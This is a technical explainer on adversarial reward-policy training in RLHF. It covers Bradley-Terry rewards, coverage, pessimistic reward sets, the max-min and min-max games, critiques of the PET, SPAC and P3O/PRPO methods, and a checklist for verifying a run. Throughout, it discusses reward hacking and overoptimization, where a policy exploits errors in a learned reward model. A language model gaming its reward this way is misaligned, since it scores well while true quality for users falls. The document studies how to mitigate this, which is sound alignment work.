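# How to check whether adversarial reward–policy training reached its pessimistic solution

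## What adversarial reward–policy training is meant to achieve

Adversarial reward–policy training trains a language model on human preferences using two learners with opposing goals. The policy is the language model itself, treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt, and its updates raise the reward its responses receive. The reward model's updates lower that reward as far as the human preference data allow. A reward model learned from limited data contains errors, and a policy trained to score highly on it tends to exploit them. Adversarial training is meant to reduce this exploitation, because a policy that still scores well under the least favourable reward the data permit has much less to gain from such errors.

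The method modifies a standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most of its vocabulary comes from there.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from preference pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method is practical because qualities such as tone and safety rarely have a single correct answer, and people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

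The Bradley–Terry model turns these marks into numbers. It gives each response y a reward r(y) and makes the annotator's choice depend only on the gap between two rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with a probability of 50 percent. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 73 percent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 percent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a noisy judge, who perceives each response's reward plus an independent random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the larger total.

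The preference loss of a reward model, L(r), is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded comparisons, which is the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over those comparisons. The maximum-likelihood reward is the reward with the lowest preference loss. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, and the comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference response makes the maximum-likelihood reward unique.

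In a simple example, one prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and the reward of b is fixed at 0. Annotators compared a with b 100 times and preferred a 70 times. They compared c with b only 4 times and preferred c 3 times. Nobody compared a with c, so the maximum-likelihood reward of each is the logarithm of its odds of being preferred to b. This is ln(70/30), about 0.85, for a and ln(3/1), about 1.10, for c.

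### Why the policy drifts towards overestimated responses

The next step trains the policy on the learned reward. The usual objective is the policy's average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

E_π[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and τ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. For a fixed reward, the best policy has a closed form, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). It weights each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

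Of the three responses, ordinary training favors c, and without a penalty the best policy always answers c. If the reference policy writes each response equally often, τ = 0.1 gives c about 92 percent of the probability, and a much heavier penalty, τ = 1, still leaves c ahead of a by 47 percent to 37. The formula doesn't include the number of comparisons, so the reward estimated for c from four comparisons counts as much as the reward estimated for a from a hundred.

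But the evidence for c is thin. If annotators were indifferent between c and b, c would still win at least three of four comparisons 31 percent of the time. With the same indifference, a would win at least 70 of 100 comparisons only about once in 25,000 tries. The problem is worse for real prompts, which have an enormous number of possible responses. If twenty responses were as poorly tested as c and truly no better than b, the chance that at least one would win three or more of its four comparisons is above 99.9 percent. A policy that maximizes reward will choose such a response.

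In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give a general bound on the loss from maximizing an estimate instead of the true objective. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option is not underestimated. But the bound includes the largest overestimate over all options, so a single large overestimate can be enough to cause a large loss. They add that bad policies usually far outnumber good ones, so an option chosen because of an error is probably a bad one.

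Overoptimization is the fall in true quality as a policy keeps raising its score on a learned reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this fall using a fixed reward model, the gold reward, as a stand-in for human judgment. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rises like the square root of the KL divergence, then declines beyond some point. The 2022 experiments also found that the KL penalty raised the learned reward a policy could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence.

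How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows like the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experimental results, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, fit that form closely. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it roughly doubles when the data grows from a thousand comparisons to a million.

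### Coverage, the reward set and pessimism

A KL budget limits how far the policy as a whole can depart from the reference policy. It does not account for coverage, which is how well the preference data constrain the reward of the responses a policy produces, so it cannot distinguish a well-covered departure from a poorly covered one.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines coverage exactly. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of two errors over all candidate reward models. The first is the model's error on the average reward gap between the policy of interest and a comparison policy. The second is its root-mean-square error on the gaps that annotators judged. A low coefficient means good coverage. With b as the comparison, the data above give 1.02 for a policy that always answers a and 5.1 for one that always answers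 c. A reward model whose typical error on the recorded pairs is 0.2 can therefore be wrong by about 0.2 on a and about 1.0 on c.

Limited coverage means that many reward models explain the data almost equally well. The reward set collects them. It contains every reward model whose preference loss exceeds the minimum by no more than a chosen allowance ζ:

R = { r : L(r) ≤ L(r̂) + ζ }, where r̂ is the maximum-likelihood reward

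For the three responses, we can approximate the log-likelihood as quadratic around its peak. If a response won a share p of n comparisons, moving its reward by d then lowers the log-likelihood by ½ · n · p(1 − p) · d². The factor n · p(1 − p) is 21 for a and 0.75 for c. If we allow a total drop of 2 nats (units of natural log-likelihood), the data become at most e², or about 7.4, times less probable. The reward of a can then fall by up to 0.44, or that of c by up to 2.31.

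| Response | Record against b | Maximum-likelihood reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 70 wins in 100 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| b | baseline | 0 | 0 |
| c | 3 wins in 4 | 1.10 | −1.21 |

Each entry in the last column uses the whole 2-nat allowance on one response. Because all the responses share that allowance, no reward model in the set gives both a and c their lowest values.

The quadratic form approximates the exact Bradley–Terry likelihood. It works well for a, whose exact lower end is 0.42, but is crude for c because four comparisons do not produce a symmetric likelihood. The exact range for c is about −1.00 to 4.19, compared with −1.21 to 3.41 under the quadratic form. The ordering is the same under both, since a is still better than b at the low end of its range, while c may be much worse than b.

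Pessimism means judging a policy by its lowest reward over the reward set. A policy that always answers a is guaranteed to score at least 0.41 above b, while one that always answers c could score as much as 1.21 below b. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives theoretical support for preferring the guarantee. It proves that a policy trained on the plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail on data where a pessimistic version comes close to the best achievable rate, provided the data meet a coverage condition.

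### The game in two forms

Putting pessimism into training produces a game. The policy player looks for the policy with the best worst case, and the adversary looks for the reward that makes the current policy look worst. With a hard limit on the preference loss, the game is:

max over π, min over r in R, of E_π[r] − E_base[r]

Zhan and colleagues analyse this form. The term E_base[r] is the average reward of a baseline policy. Without it, an adversary could subtract a million from every reward. The preference loss would stay the same, but every policy would look equally bad. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels any such shift and leaves only differences between rewards, which are all that comparisons measure. In the example, the baseline policy always answers b, whose reward is 0, so the subtracted term is 0.

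The pessimistic choice also depends on the baseline. If the baseline always answered c, staying with c would give a margin of zero under every reward. Moving to a would risk a negative margin, because the reward for c is uncertain, so the pessimistic choice would be c. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, therefore require the data to cover the baseline, and their experiments use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline.

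Zhan and colleagues prove that, in the hard-limit game, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any target policy the data cover. The shortfall grows with the coverage coefficient and shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If the target is the baseline itself, the coefficient is zero and the learned policy should be at least as good as the baseline. The proof assumes that some reward model in the class matches the true reward, and it sets ζ large enough for the reward set to contain that model with high probability. It also assumes that the learned policy is a solution to the game.

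That last assumption is the hard one. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the constrained problem intractable for general model classes, which include neural networks. The practical alternative drops the limit and charges the adversary for poor fit:

max over π, min over r, of E_π[r] − E_base[r] + λ · L(r)

The coefficient λ is the data-fit weight. A larger λ penalizes departures from the data more heavily, which weakens the adversary. If λ is very small, the reward model becomes too pessimistic and also scores good policies too low, which steers training away from them.

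Zhan and colleagues suggest solving this version by alternating gradient steps. The policy generates a response. The reward model takes a step that lowers its score on that response, raises its score on a response from the baseline policy, and improves its fit to a recorded comparison. The policy then takes a step towards responses with higher reward, and the cycle repeats.

Published versions differ in ways that affect how their settings compare. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, multiply the summed preference loss by the weight, as in the formula above. Liu and colleagues average the loss over the N comparisons and put a coefficient η on the reward term, so a larger η makes their adversary stronger. Their η corresponds to λ = 1/(ηN) in the notation here. Kang and Oh warn against adding the excess loss without a multiplier, because the statistical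 guarantee no longer follows. They instead penalize how much the adversary's reward gaps differ from those of the maximum-likelihood reward.

Researchers also disagree about whether the game should include a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues include it, partly because it gives the policy's best response a closed form. Xu and colleagues leave it out, arguing that the adversary already supplies enough pessimism. To make the game easier to train, they replace the policy player with rejection sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. On a summarization dataset, their pessimistic reward model raised the win rate of rejection sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. They then trained a policy on that reward model without a KL penalty, and the policy moved far from the dataset's responses while still performing well. This is decent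 evidence that a pessimistic reward can do some of what the KL penalty usually does, but a better win rate alone doesn't show that training solved the game.

The hard limit and the weight are not directly interchangeable. In the quadratic version of the example, a limit of 2 nats lowers the reward of a single response by two standard errors, while the weighted form lowers its value in the game by the variance divided by 2λ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression in a different way, using an adversary that is penalized for departing from a normally distributed belief about the reward. A high penalty leaves the average reward unchanged, and as the penalty falls to zero the adversary approaches the full worst case.

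The variance for c is 28 times that for a, so the same weight λ affects the two very differently. To stop the adversary at exactly 2 nats, the weight has to be about 0.11 against a policy that always answers a and about 0.58 against one that always answers c. A reader therefore can't tell from λ alone how large a reward set the adversary searched.

### How a run can miss its target

Adversarial reward–policy training aims to reach the pessimistic solution, which is the policy with the highest worst-case margin over the baseline. For the three responses, that policy mixes a and c, with most of its weight on a. A training run can finish, and even produce a good model, without reaching the pessimistic solution.

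The adversary may be too weak. Suppose the reward model reaches only rewards that incur a penalty of 0.02 nats, because λ is too large or because it takes too few training steps. It can then lower the reward for response c only from 1.10 to 0.87, and for a from 0.85 to 0.80. Response c still has the highest reward, so the policy ends up roughly the same as under ordinary training, despite the adversary.

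The policy and the adversary may not settle. Xu and colleagues name instability as the main difficulty of this kind of training, since the policy has to optimize against a changing reward. In the example, when the policy answers c, the adversary's best reply lowers c's reward to −1.21 and leaves a's at 0.85, so the policy switches to a. The adversary then uses its allowance to lower a's reward to 0.41, while c's returns to 1.10, so the policy switches back to c. At each turn one player can still gain by switching, so the duality gap, which is the sum of those possible gains, never reaches zero, and the final checkpoint depends on when the run stopped.

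Or the result may be good because the reference policy seldom wrote the poorly tested response. Suppose the reference policy writes a 60 percent of the time, b 35 percent and c, the poorly tested response, 5 percent. Ordinary training on the maximum-likelihood reward with τ = 1, with no adversary, then gives a policy that answers a 74 percent of the time and c only 8 percent. If the run had included an adversary, even one that did nothing, its designer could easily have credited the adversary with the result.

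## Writing down which solution the run should reach

You can't check whether a run reached its pessimistic solution until you have written that solution down. Published methods differ on who moves first, what each player may choose, how heavily they penalize a poor fit to the data, whether they apply a KL penalty, and which policy they return. In the example with responses a, b and c, getting one of these details wrong changes the solution from a policy that answers c about one time in twenty to one that always answers c.

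### The solution of the example

Take the hard-limit game with an allowance of 2 nats, a baseline that always answers b, and no KL penalty. A policy that answers c with probability q and a the rest of the time has the worst-case reward

m(q) = 0.85 + 0.25q − 2 · √((1 − q)²/21 + q²/0.75)

The first two terms are the policy's average maximum-likelihood reward. The square root is the standard error of that average, and a 2-nat allowance lets the adversary lower the average by two standard errors.

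| Share of answers that are c | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 50% | −0.20 |
| 100% | −1.21 |

The maximum lies at q = 5.4 percent, so the pessimistic policy gives response a about 95 percent of the time and response c about 5 percent, with a worst-case reward of 0.43. Including a little c raises the worst-case reward because the adversary has to split a single allowance between the two responses. The exact Bradley–Terry likelihood gives nearly the same result, with 6 percent for c and a worst-case reward of 0.44.

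Against this policy, the adversary lowers a's reward by 0.42 and c's by 0.67, leaving both at 0.43. It uses 1.83 of its 2 nats on a, the response the policy nearly always gives. The two rewards must be equal, because otherwise the policy would gain by giving the higher-reward response more often. Neither player can gain by switching, so this policy and reward form a saddle point. The weighted game has the same saddle point if the data-fit weight λ on the summed preference loss is about 0.108.

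### Why the order of moves matters

In the max-min game, the policy commits first and the adversarial reward model responds; the min-max game reverses the order. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min value can't exceed the min-max value. In the example, both values are 0.43.

The max-min and min-max problems aren't interchangeable even when their values are equal. Max-min produces a policy, while min-max produces a reward that someone still has to train a policy on.

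Here the min-max reward is 0.43 for a, 0 for b and 0.43 for c, so training a greedy policy on it does not favor a over c. A policy that always answers c scores 0.43, the same as the 95/5 mixture, but its worst case over the reward set is −1.21. The adversary had lowered the reward for c only until the policy stopped gaining from choosing c. It would have lowered that reward much further against a policy that relied on c, but the reward is now frozen.

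Adding a KL penalty this late doesn't fix the problem. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the policy splits its answers almost evenly between a and c, and its worst case is about −0.20. The same problem can affect any method that trains a reward adversarially, freezes it, and then trains the final policy on it.

### When the min-max reward does give the pessimistic policy

Liu and colleagues prove that the problem disappears under two conditions. One concerns the reward class, and the other is that a KL penalty belongs to the game from the start. Their Theorem 5.6 is about this objective, written here in the notation used above:

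φ(π, r) = E_π[r] − E_base[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · L(r)

The proof first shows that max-min and min-max have the same value. Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem gives this equality if φ is concave in the policy, which it is, and "convex-like" in the reward. Convex-like means that for any two reward models in the class, and any weighting of them, the class contains a third model whose φ is no higher than the weighted average of theirs under every policy. The reward class must also be compact, which rules out rewards that grow without bound.

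Now let π_pess be a max-min policy and r_adv a min-max reward. Since the two values are equal, the duality gap of this pair is zero:

[max over π of φ(π, r_adv) − φ(π_pess, r_adv)] + [φ(π_pess, r_adv) − min over r of φ(π_pess, r)] = 0

Neither bracket can be negative, so both are zero. The first one being zero means that π_pess is a best response to r_adv.

The argument so far also holds without a KL penalty, but the last step uses one. Without the penalty, the 95/5 mixture in the example is a best response to the frozen reward, but so is always answering c. With the penalty, the closed form for KL-penalized training gives exactly one best response, so if π_pess is a best response to r_adv, training on r_adv has to produce π_pess.

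If we add τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy to the example, the pessimistic policy becomes 92 percent a, 1 percent b and 7 percent c. The adversarial reward becomes 0.45 for a, 0 for b and 0.19 for c, so the two leading responses no longer tie. Putting those rewards into the closed form gives the same policy. In this example, the penalty lowers the policy's worst-case reward only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.42.

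Despite the theorem, a real run can still go wrong if the final policy uses a different τ or reference policy from the game, or if the reward is not accurate on the scale of τ. Liu and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 1/√N in their guarantee, which is 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons. At τ = 0.01, changing the reward gap by about 0.03 is enough to turn a 95/5 mixture into an even one. An error of 0.05 in c's favor would raise c's share from about 5 percent to about 90 percent.

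Any convex reward class meets this condition, including linear reward models. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging the outputs of two of them usually gives a function that no network of that size computes exactly. Suppose the class contained only two reward models, (0.41, 0, 1.10) and (0.85, 0, −1.21) for a, b and c, both with a loss of 2 nats. The max-min policy answers a 84 percent of the time and c 16 percent, and its worst-case expected reward is 0.52. The min-max reward is the second model, and the best response to it is always a, which has a worst-case reward of only 0.41. The max-min value is 0.52 and the min-max value is 0.85, so no saddle point exists, and a small KL penalty doesn't create one.

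A large network is far more flexible than a class of two models, so its gap may well be small, but the theorem doesn't show this, so the gap should be measured in a run. Liu and colleagues also rewrite the min-max problem as a direct loss on the policy. This loss includes an imitation term, which could limit overoptimization by itself.

### PET and the frozen reward

Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) has no KL penalty. It starts from the maximum-likelihood reward model. At each step, rejection sampling picks the best of n responses from a base model, and an update lowers that response's score relative to a reference response while still fitting the comparisons. PET then freezes the reward and produces the final policy with either the same best-of-n procedure or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

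This is the min-max order without a KL penalty, so the frozen-reward problem applies. The paper nevertheless states a guarantee that the best-of-n policy trained on the learned reward would be nearly as good as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof, in appendix A.3, depends on a step that we can test with the example.

Write f(r, π) for their objective, r_adv for the learned reward, π_fin for the final policy and r_true for the true reward. The step needs

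f(r_adv, π_fin) ≤ f(r_true, π_fin)

This would hold if r_adv were the adversary's best reply to π_fin. But PET chooses r_adv to minimize the score of whichever policy does best against each reward, and that gives only

f(r_adv, π_fin) ≤ max over π of f(r_true, π)

The right-hand side is now the best score any policy could get under the true reward, which may be far above π_fin's score. Suppose the final policy always answers c and the true rewards are 0.85, 0 and −1.21. The learned and true rewards fit the data equally well, at 2 nats each, so the fit terms cancel and the step requires 0.43 ≤ −1.21, which is false.

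More comparisons between a and b wouldn't fix the argument. If a had a million comparisons and c still had four, the min-max reward would again give both the same score, about 0.84, and c could still be much worse than a. The step holds if the learned reward and the final policy form a saddle point, but the proof assumes only that the reward solves the min-max problem.

Restricting the policy to best-of-n sampling can leave the game without a saddle point. With n = 64, as in most of the PET experiments, and a base model that writes a, b and c equally often, all three responses almost certainly appear among the draws, so the procedure in effect always returns the top-scoring one. If a fixed rule breaks ties, the only available policies are always a, always b and always c, and the best guarantee among them is 0.41. The min-max value is still 0.43, so this restricted game has no saddle point.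 Real prompts have far more possible responses than a sampler can draw, so best-of-64 stays random, but a mixture of two best-of-n policies still may not be a best-of-n policy.

Gradient descent also has a problem at a tie. Xu and colleagues justify their update by noting that a small change in the reward has no first-order effect through the policy, because the policy is already optimal. That argument fails exactly where a and c tie, because the best response jumps from one to the other. Near the solution, the sampler would alternate between them, choosing a on about 95 percent of steps. The run's history would then contain the pessimistic mixture even though the frozen reward does not identify it.

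The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the PPO version. The reward model learned to be pessimistic about best-of-64 policies, whose KL divergence from the model they sample from is at most about 3.2 nats. The unregularized PPO policy ended at a KL divergence of 114 from the reference model.

### The data-fit weight needs a unit

A weight's meaning depends on whether it multiplies the summed or the average loss, and PET's theorem mixes the two. Xu and colleagues apply their weight to the summed loss but make it grow like √N, a rule that comes from Liu and colleagues' analysis of the average loss. Converting the rule to the summed loss means dividing by N, so the weight has to shrink like 1/√N. Xu and colleagues probably intended the average, because the PET appendix equates the expected loss on a minibatch with the loss on the whole dataset, which makes sense only for an average. Their experiments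 use a weight of 10. With 100,000 comparisons, the equivalent weight on the summed loss is 0.0001 if that 10 multiplies the average, but 10 if it multiplies the sum.

Applying the weight to the wrong form of the loss can change the policy's answer. In the example, with its 104 comparisons, the correct weight is 0.108 on the summed loss or 11.2 on the average loss. Applying 11.2 to the sum would leave the adversary barely able to lower any reward, and the policy would always answer c. Applying 0.108 to the average would let the adversary lower the rewards of a and c to the baseline's with almost no penalty, and the policy would answer b about 98 percent of the time. Training might converge in both cases, but to the solution of a different game from the intended one.

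The written target also needs to include bounds on the reward. If no annotator compared a response with any other, its reward doesn't affect the preference loss, so the adversary can lower it to the minimum the reward class allows. The proofs for all these reward games assume bounded rewards. If a reward model has no explicit bound, its architecture, learning rate and number of training steps still limit the reward in practice, but at a level no one chose.

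### SPAC in theory and in the experiments

*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) avoids the frozen reward by keeping every policy the game produces. Each round of its theoretical algorithm first finds the reward that minimizes the current policy's margin over reference responses plus λ times the average preference loss. It then updates the policy by multiplying each response's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with the response's reward. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a uniform mixture of the policies, which picks one of them at random for each response.

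The theorem bounds how far this mixture falls short of the best possible policy. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, and the rest in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The theorem requires the data-fit weight to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

The language-model experiments depart from this in three ways. They run only three rounds, each on about 20,000 fresh prompts, so the term that depends on the number of rounds is unlikely to become small. They set the weight to 1, although the square root of 20,000 is about 141 before any of the theorem's constants. They also evaluate the three successive checkpoints individually and don't evaluate the mixture, although the theorem gives no guarantee for any single checkpoint.

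Ji and colleagues say they used a small weight because very large weights can make training numerically unstable. For the same reason, they changed the term that lowers the policy's reward. In the theory this term is linear, so the adversary gains as much from the tenth unit of reduction as from the first. In the experiments they passed the margin through a log-sigmoid function, so the pressure fades as the policy's response scores further below the reference responses. The pressure is half that of the linear term when the responses score equally, and about 2 percent when the policy's response scores 4 units lower.

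That is a reasonable way to stabilize training, but it also makes the adversary weaker at the same nominal weight. With only this change to the example and λ still at 0.108, the shared reward of a and c settles at 0.58 instead of 0.43, and the adversary uses 0.84 nats instead of 2. The policy barely changes, with c's share rising from 5.4 to 6.5 percent. However, the reward model would now overstate the policy's guaranteed reward, giving 0.58 when the true worst case over the 2-nat reward set is 0.43.

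The paper treats a near-zero loss in the third round as a sign that the method is close to convergence. But the loss uses log-sigmoid terms, so it approaches zero whenever the reward gaps become large, even if a player could still gain by changing strategy.

Their formal statement of the game has a subtler ambiguity. It is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and anticipates the follower's reply. The policy leads, and its payoff is its reward margin alone, while the reward model's objective also includes the data-fit penalty. In the max-min objective of Liu and colleagues, both players' objectives include the penalty. The difference matters because the policy's choice changes how much fit the reward model gives up. In the quadratic example, leaving the penalty out of the policy's payoff has the same effect as halving λ, and lowers c's share from 5.4 to 4.4 percent. The theoretical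 algorithm solves the version with the penalty, since its policy step treats the current reward as fixed. Even when the algorithm works correctly, its output would fail a test against the literal Stackelberg game by a small amount.

### P3O and PRPO

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) starts from a preference model instead of a reward. The model gives the probability p(y, y′) that people prefer response y to response y′, and it allows cyclic preferences. In the paper's ideal target, the policy chooses first, then an opponent policy and a preference model choose whatever is worst for it. The preference model's loss must stay within a fixed allowance of the best achievable preference loss, much like the reward's loss in the hard-limit game.

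The opponent must be restricted too. Suppose annotators always prefer response 1 to response 2 and never see response 3. An unrestricted opponent can play response 3 under a preference model in which it beats both other responses. The policy can counter this only by playing response 3 itself, and the supposedly pessimistic solution does so half the time. Gupta and colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover. They prove that the resulting policy wins at least half its comparisons against any covered policy, up to an error that depends on coverage and on how much the plausible preference models disagree.

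The algorithm they run, P3O, only approximates that target. It trains the policy to maximize its win probability against a comparator, minus a KL penalty. It trains the preference model to lower that win probability, with a penalty for departing from the maximum-likelihood preferences. The comparator is a moving average of past policies, with an optional share of the policy that generated the data. PRPO is the same algorithm with win probabilities that come from a Bradley–Terry reward. According to the paper, the tractable objective is only an upper bound on the exact one, up to a constant, so maximizing one isn't equivalent to maximizing the other.

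The printed formula needs a correction before anyone tests against it. It subtracts the penalty for leaving the maximum-likelihood preferences, but the algorithm trains the preference model to minimize the whole objective, so the penalty as printed would push the preference model away from the data. The paper describes the penalty as keeping the model close to the maximum-likelihood fit, which requires a plus sign. The paper is also inconsistent about which responses the penalty is measured on. The main text uses responses from the data policy, while the algorithm box uses responses from the reference policy.

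Even with the sign corrected, the moving comparator creates a bigger problem. The language-model experiments leave out the optional share of the data policy, so the comparator is a moving average of past policies only. If training settles, that average converges to the current policy. Any consistent preference model gives a policy a 50 percent chance of beating itself, so the adversary then gains nothing by changing its preferences. The penalty pulls those preferences back to the maximum-likelihood fit, at least on the responses where the penalty applies.

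In the three-response example, with the penalty covering all three responses and a light KL penalty, a fully settled PRPO run would therefore have the maximum-likelihood rewards and answer c, which isn't the pessimistic solution. A finite run may stop long before it settles, and the adversary can still help before then. Both methods resisted overoptimization across 20,000 training steps. But the target for such a run has to include the speed of the moving average and the stopping time, because the equilibrium alone doesn't describe what makes the run pessimistic. Including some of the data policy in the comparator would keep the comparator distinct from the current policy, so the pressure would persist.

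### Games with the roles reversed

Some recent methods also train a policy and a reward model against each other, but for the opposite purpose. They use the policy to find errors in the reward model and train the reward model to remove them.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of this kind. The policy's responses serve as hard training examples, and the reward model minimizes its ranking and calibration errors on them. The method uses no new human labels. It counts a response as good if its current reward is above the reward model's own estimate of the average for that prompt, and as bad if it is below. The paper proves that ordinary reward maximization pushes the policy towards responses that raise the reward model's loss, provided that pursuing higher reward exposes the reward model's errors, the loss is sensitive to those errors, and the KL penalty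 doesn't dominate.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives a more general version. It studies learned simulators and presents reward hacking in RLHF as another application. The policy player chooses a policy to maximize the absolute difference between the policy's true value and the value that the model predicts, and the model player chooses a model to minimize that difference. Because the difference is absolute, scoring a good response too low counts as much against a reward model as scoring a bad response too high, whereas the adversary in a pessimistic game deliberately seeks low scores.

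The two aims give very different results in the example. Dann and colleagues let the model player collect true data from the environment. Suppose instead that it had only the 104 comparisons and chose rewards to minimize the worst-case error over the reward set. Under the quadratic approximation, the plausible rewards for c run from −1.21 to 3.41, so the estimate that minimizes this error is the midpoint, 1.10. For a, the midpoint is 0.85. These midpoints are the maximum-likelihood rewards, and a greedy policy trained on them always answers c.

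A run can solve an accuracy game without reaching the pessimistic solution. Terms such as "adversarial" and "minimax" can describe either kind of game, but the reward model's update shows which one a run uses. In a pessimistic game, the update lowers the scores of the current policy's responses relative to the baseline's until the worse fit to the data outweighs the gain. In an accuracy game, it raises or lowers those scores to match the labels.

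### The specification

The form below sets the target before testing begins. Its last column describes the three-response game without a KL penalty. For a language model, nobody can compute the final row in advance, so it should state the condition that neither player can gain by switching, and the largest gain the tester will accept.

| Entry | What to record | Three-response example |
|---|---|---|
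| Purpose of the reward model | Lowest plausible score for the policy, or greatest accuracy | Lowest plausible score |
| Order of moves | Max-min or min-max; if min-max, why its best response should be pessimistic | Max-min |
| Policies allowed | Architecture, sampling method, and whether mixtures of checkpoints count | Any mixture of a, b and c |
| Rewards allowed | Architecture, starting point, and upper and lower bounds | Any values for a and c that meet the fit rule; b is 0 |
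| Baseline policy | The exact responses or model, and whether it changes during training | Always b; never changes |
| Fit to the data | Hard limit or weight; summed or averaged loss; number of comparisons | At most 2 nats above the minimum summed loss; 104 comparisons |
| Equivalent weight | The same setting converted to both units | 0.108 on the sum; 11.2 on the average |
| Policy's payoff | Reward margin or win probability, and whether it includes the data-fit penalty | Reward margin; a hard limit has no penalty term |
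| KL penalty | Coefficient, direction and reference policy, both in the game and in any later training | None |
| Changes made for stability | Log-sigmoid terms, clipping, moving averages, early stopping | None |
| Policy returned | Last iterate, average policy, or a new policy trained on a frozen reward | The max-min policy itself |
| Expected solution | The policy, the adversarial reward and the worst-case reward | 95% a and 5% c; rewards of 0.43 for a and c; worst case 0.43 |

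## Checking that the adversarial reward still fits the preference data

The specification limits how much worse the adversarial reward may fit the data than the maximum-likelihood reward does. The check scores the same recorded comparisons with both rewards and, for each comparison, subtracts the maximum-likelihood reward's preference loss from the adversarial reward's. A positive total means that adversarial training worsened the fit to lower the policy's score.

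### The size of the signal

In the three-response example, the exact Bradley–Terry likelihood puts the adversarial rewards of a and c both at 0.44.

| Recorded choice | Count | Loss, maximum-likelihood reward | Loss, adversarial reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 70 | 0.357 | 0.497 | +0.140 |
| b over a | 30 | 1.204 | 0.937 | −0.267 |
| c over b | 3 | 0.288 | 0.497 | +0.209 |
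| b over c | 1 | 1.386 | 0.937 | −0.449 |

The count-weighted differences add up to 2.0 nats, the whole allowance. That averages only 0.019 nats per comparison, but the individual differences are many times larger.

A change this small is easy to miss in a training log. Logs usually show the average loss on the current minibatch, and Xu and colleagues used minibatches of 128 comparisons. With data like these, the difference in average loss between an early minibatch and a late one has a standard error of 0.039 nats, twice the change itself. Scoring both rewards on the same minibatch reduces the standard error to 0.017 nats.

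Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for such paired comparisons. If d̄ is the average difference over n comparisons and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the 95 percent confidence interval is

d̄ ± 1.96 · s/√n

Pairing the losses by comparison cancels most of the variation because both rewards have high losses on the same comparisons. For 104 comparisons like those in the table, pairing reduces the standard error from 0.043 to 0.019. The paired interval runs from −0.018 to 0.056.

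Preference datasets often contain several comparisons for the same prompt, and these aren't independent. Adding up the deviations from d̄ within each prompt before squaring them accounts for this. Miller found that the equivalent correction on one reading-comprehension test tripled the standard error. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing and clustering.

If the tester scores all the training comparisons, the measured rise in loss has no sampling error and needs no confidence interval, because the reward set depends on the loss on exactly those comparisons. If the tester scores only a random m of the N comparisons, the estimate of a total rise of ζ has a standard error of √(2ζ(N/m − 1)) in the quadratic approximation. Scoring half the data therefore gives a standard error of 2 nats on a rise of 2 nats.

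The scoring pass should turn off dropout and use 32-bit arithmetic. Over 100,000 comparisons, 2 nats averages 0.00002 nats per comparison, but bfloat16, the 16-bit number format used in PET's training, rounds rewards just above 1 to steps of about 0.008.

Some methods have no separate reward model to score. Liu and colleagues define the reward through the policy, as τ · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt that cancels in every comparison. Ji and colleagues define each round's reward by the change from one policy to the next, so the tester needs both checkpoints to recover it.

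### What held-out pairs add

Held-out comparisons can't confirm that a reward stayed within a small log-likelihood allowance. Even if the maximum-likelihood reward were exactly true, detecting a 2-nat drop in total training log-likelihood at two standard errors would require about four times as many held-out comparisons as training comparisons. With 100,000 training comparisons and 5,000 held-out ones, the drop would have to be about 160 nats to be detected at that level.

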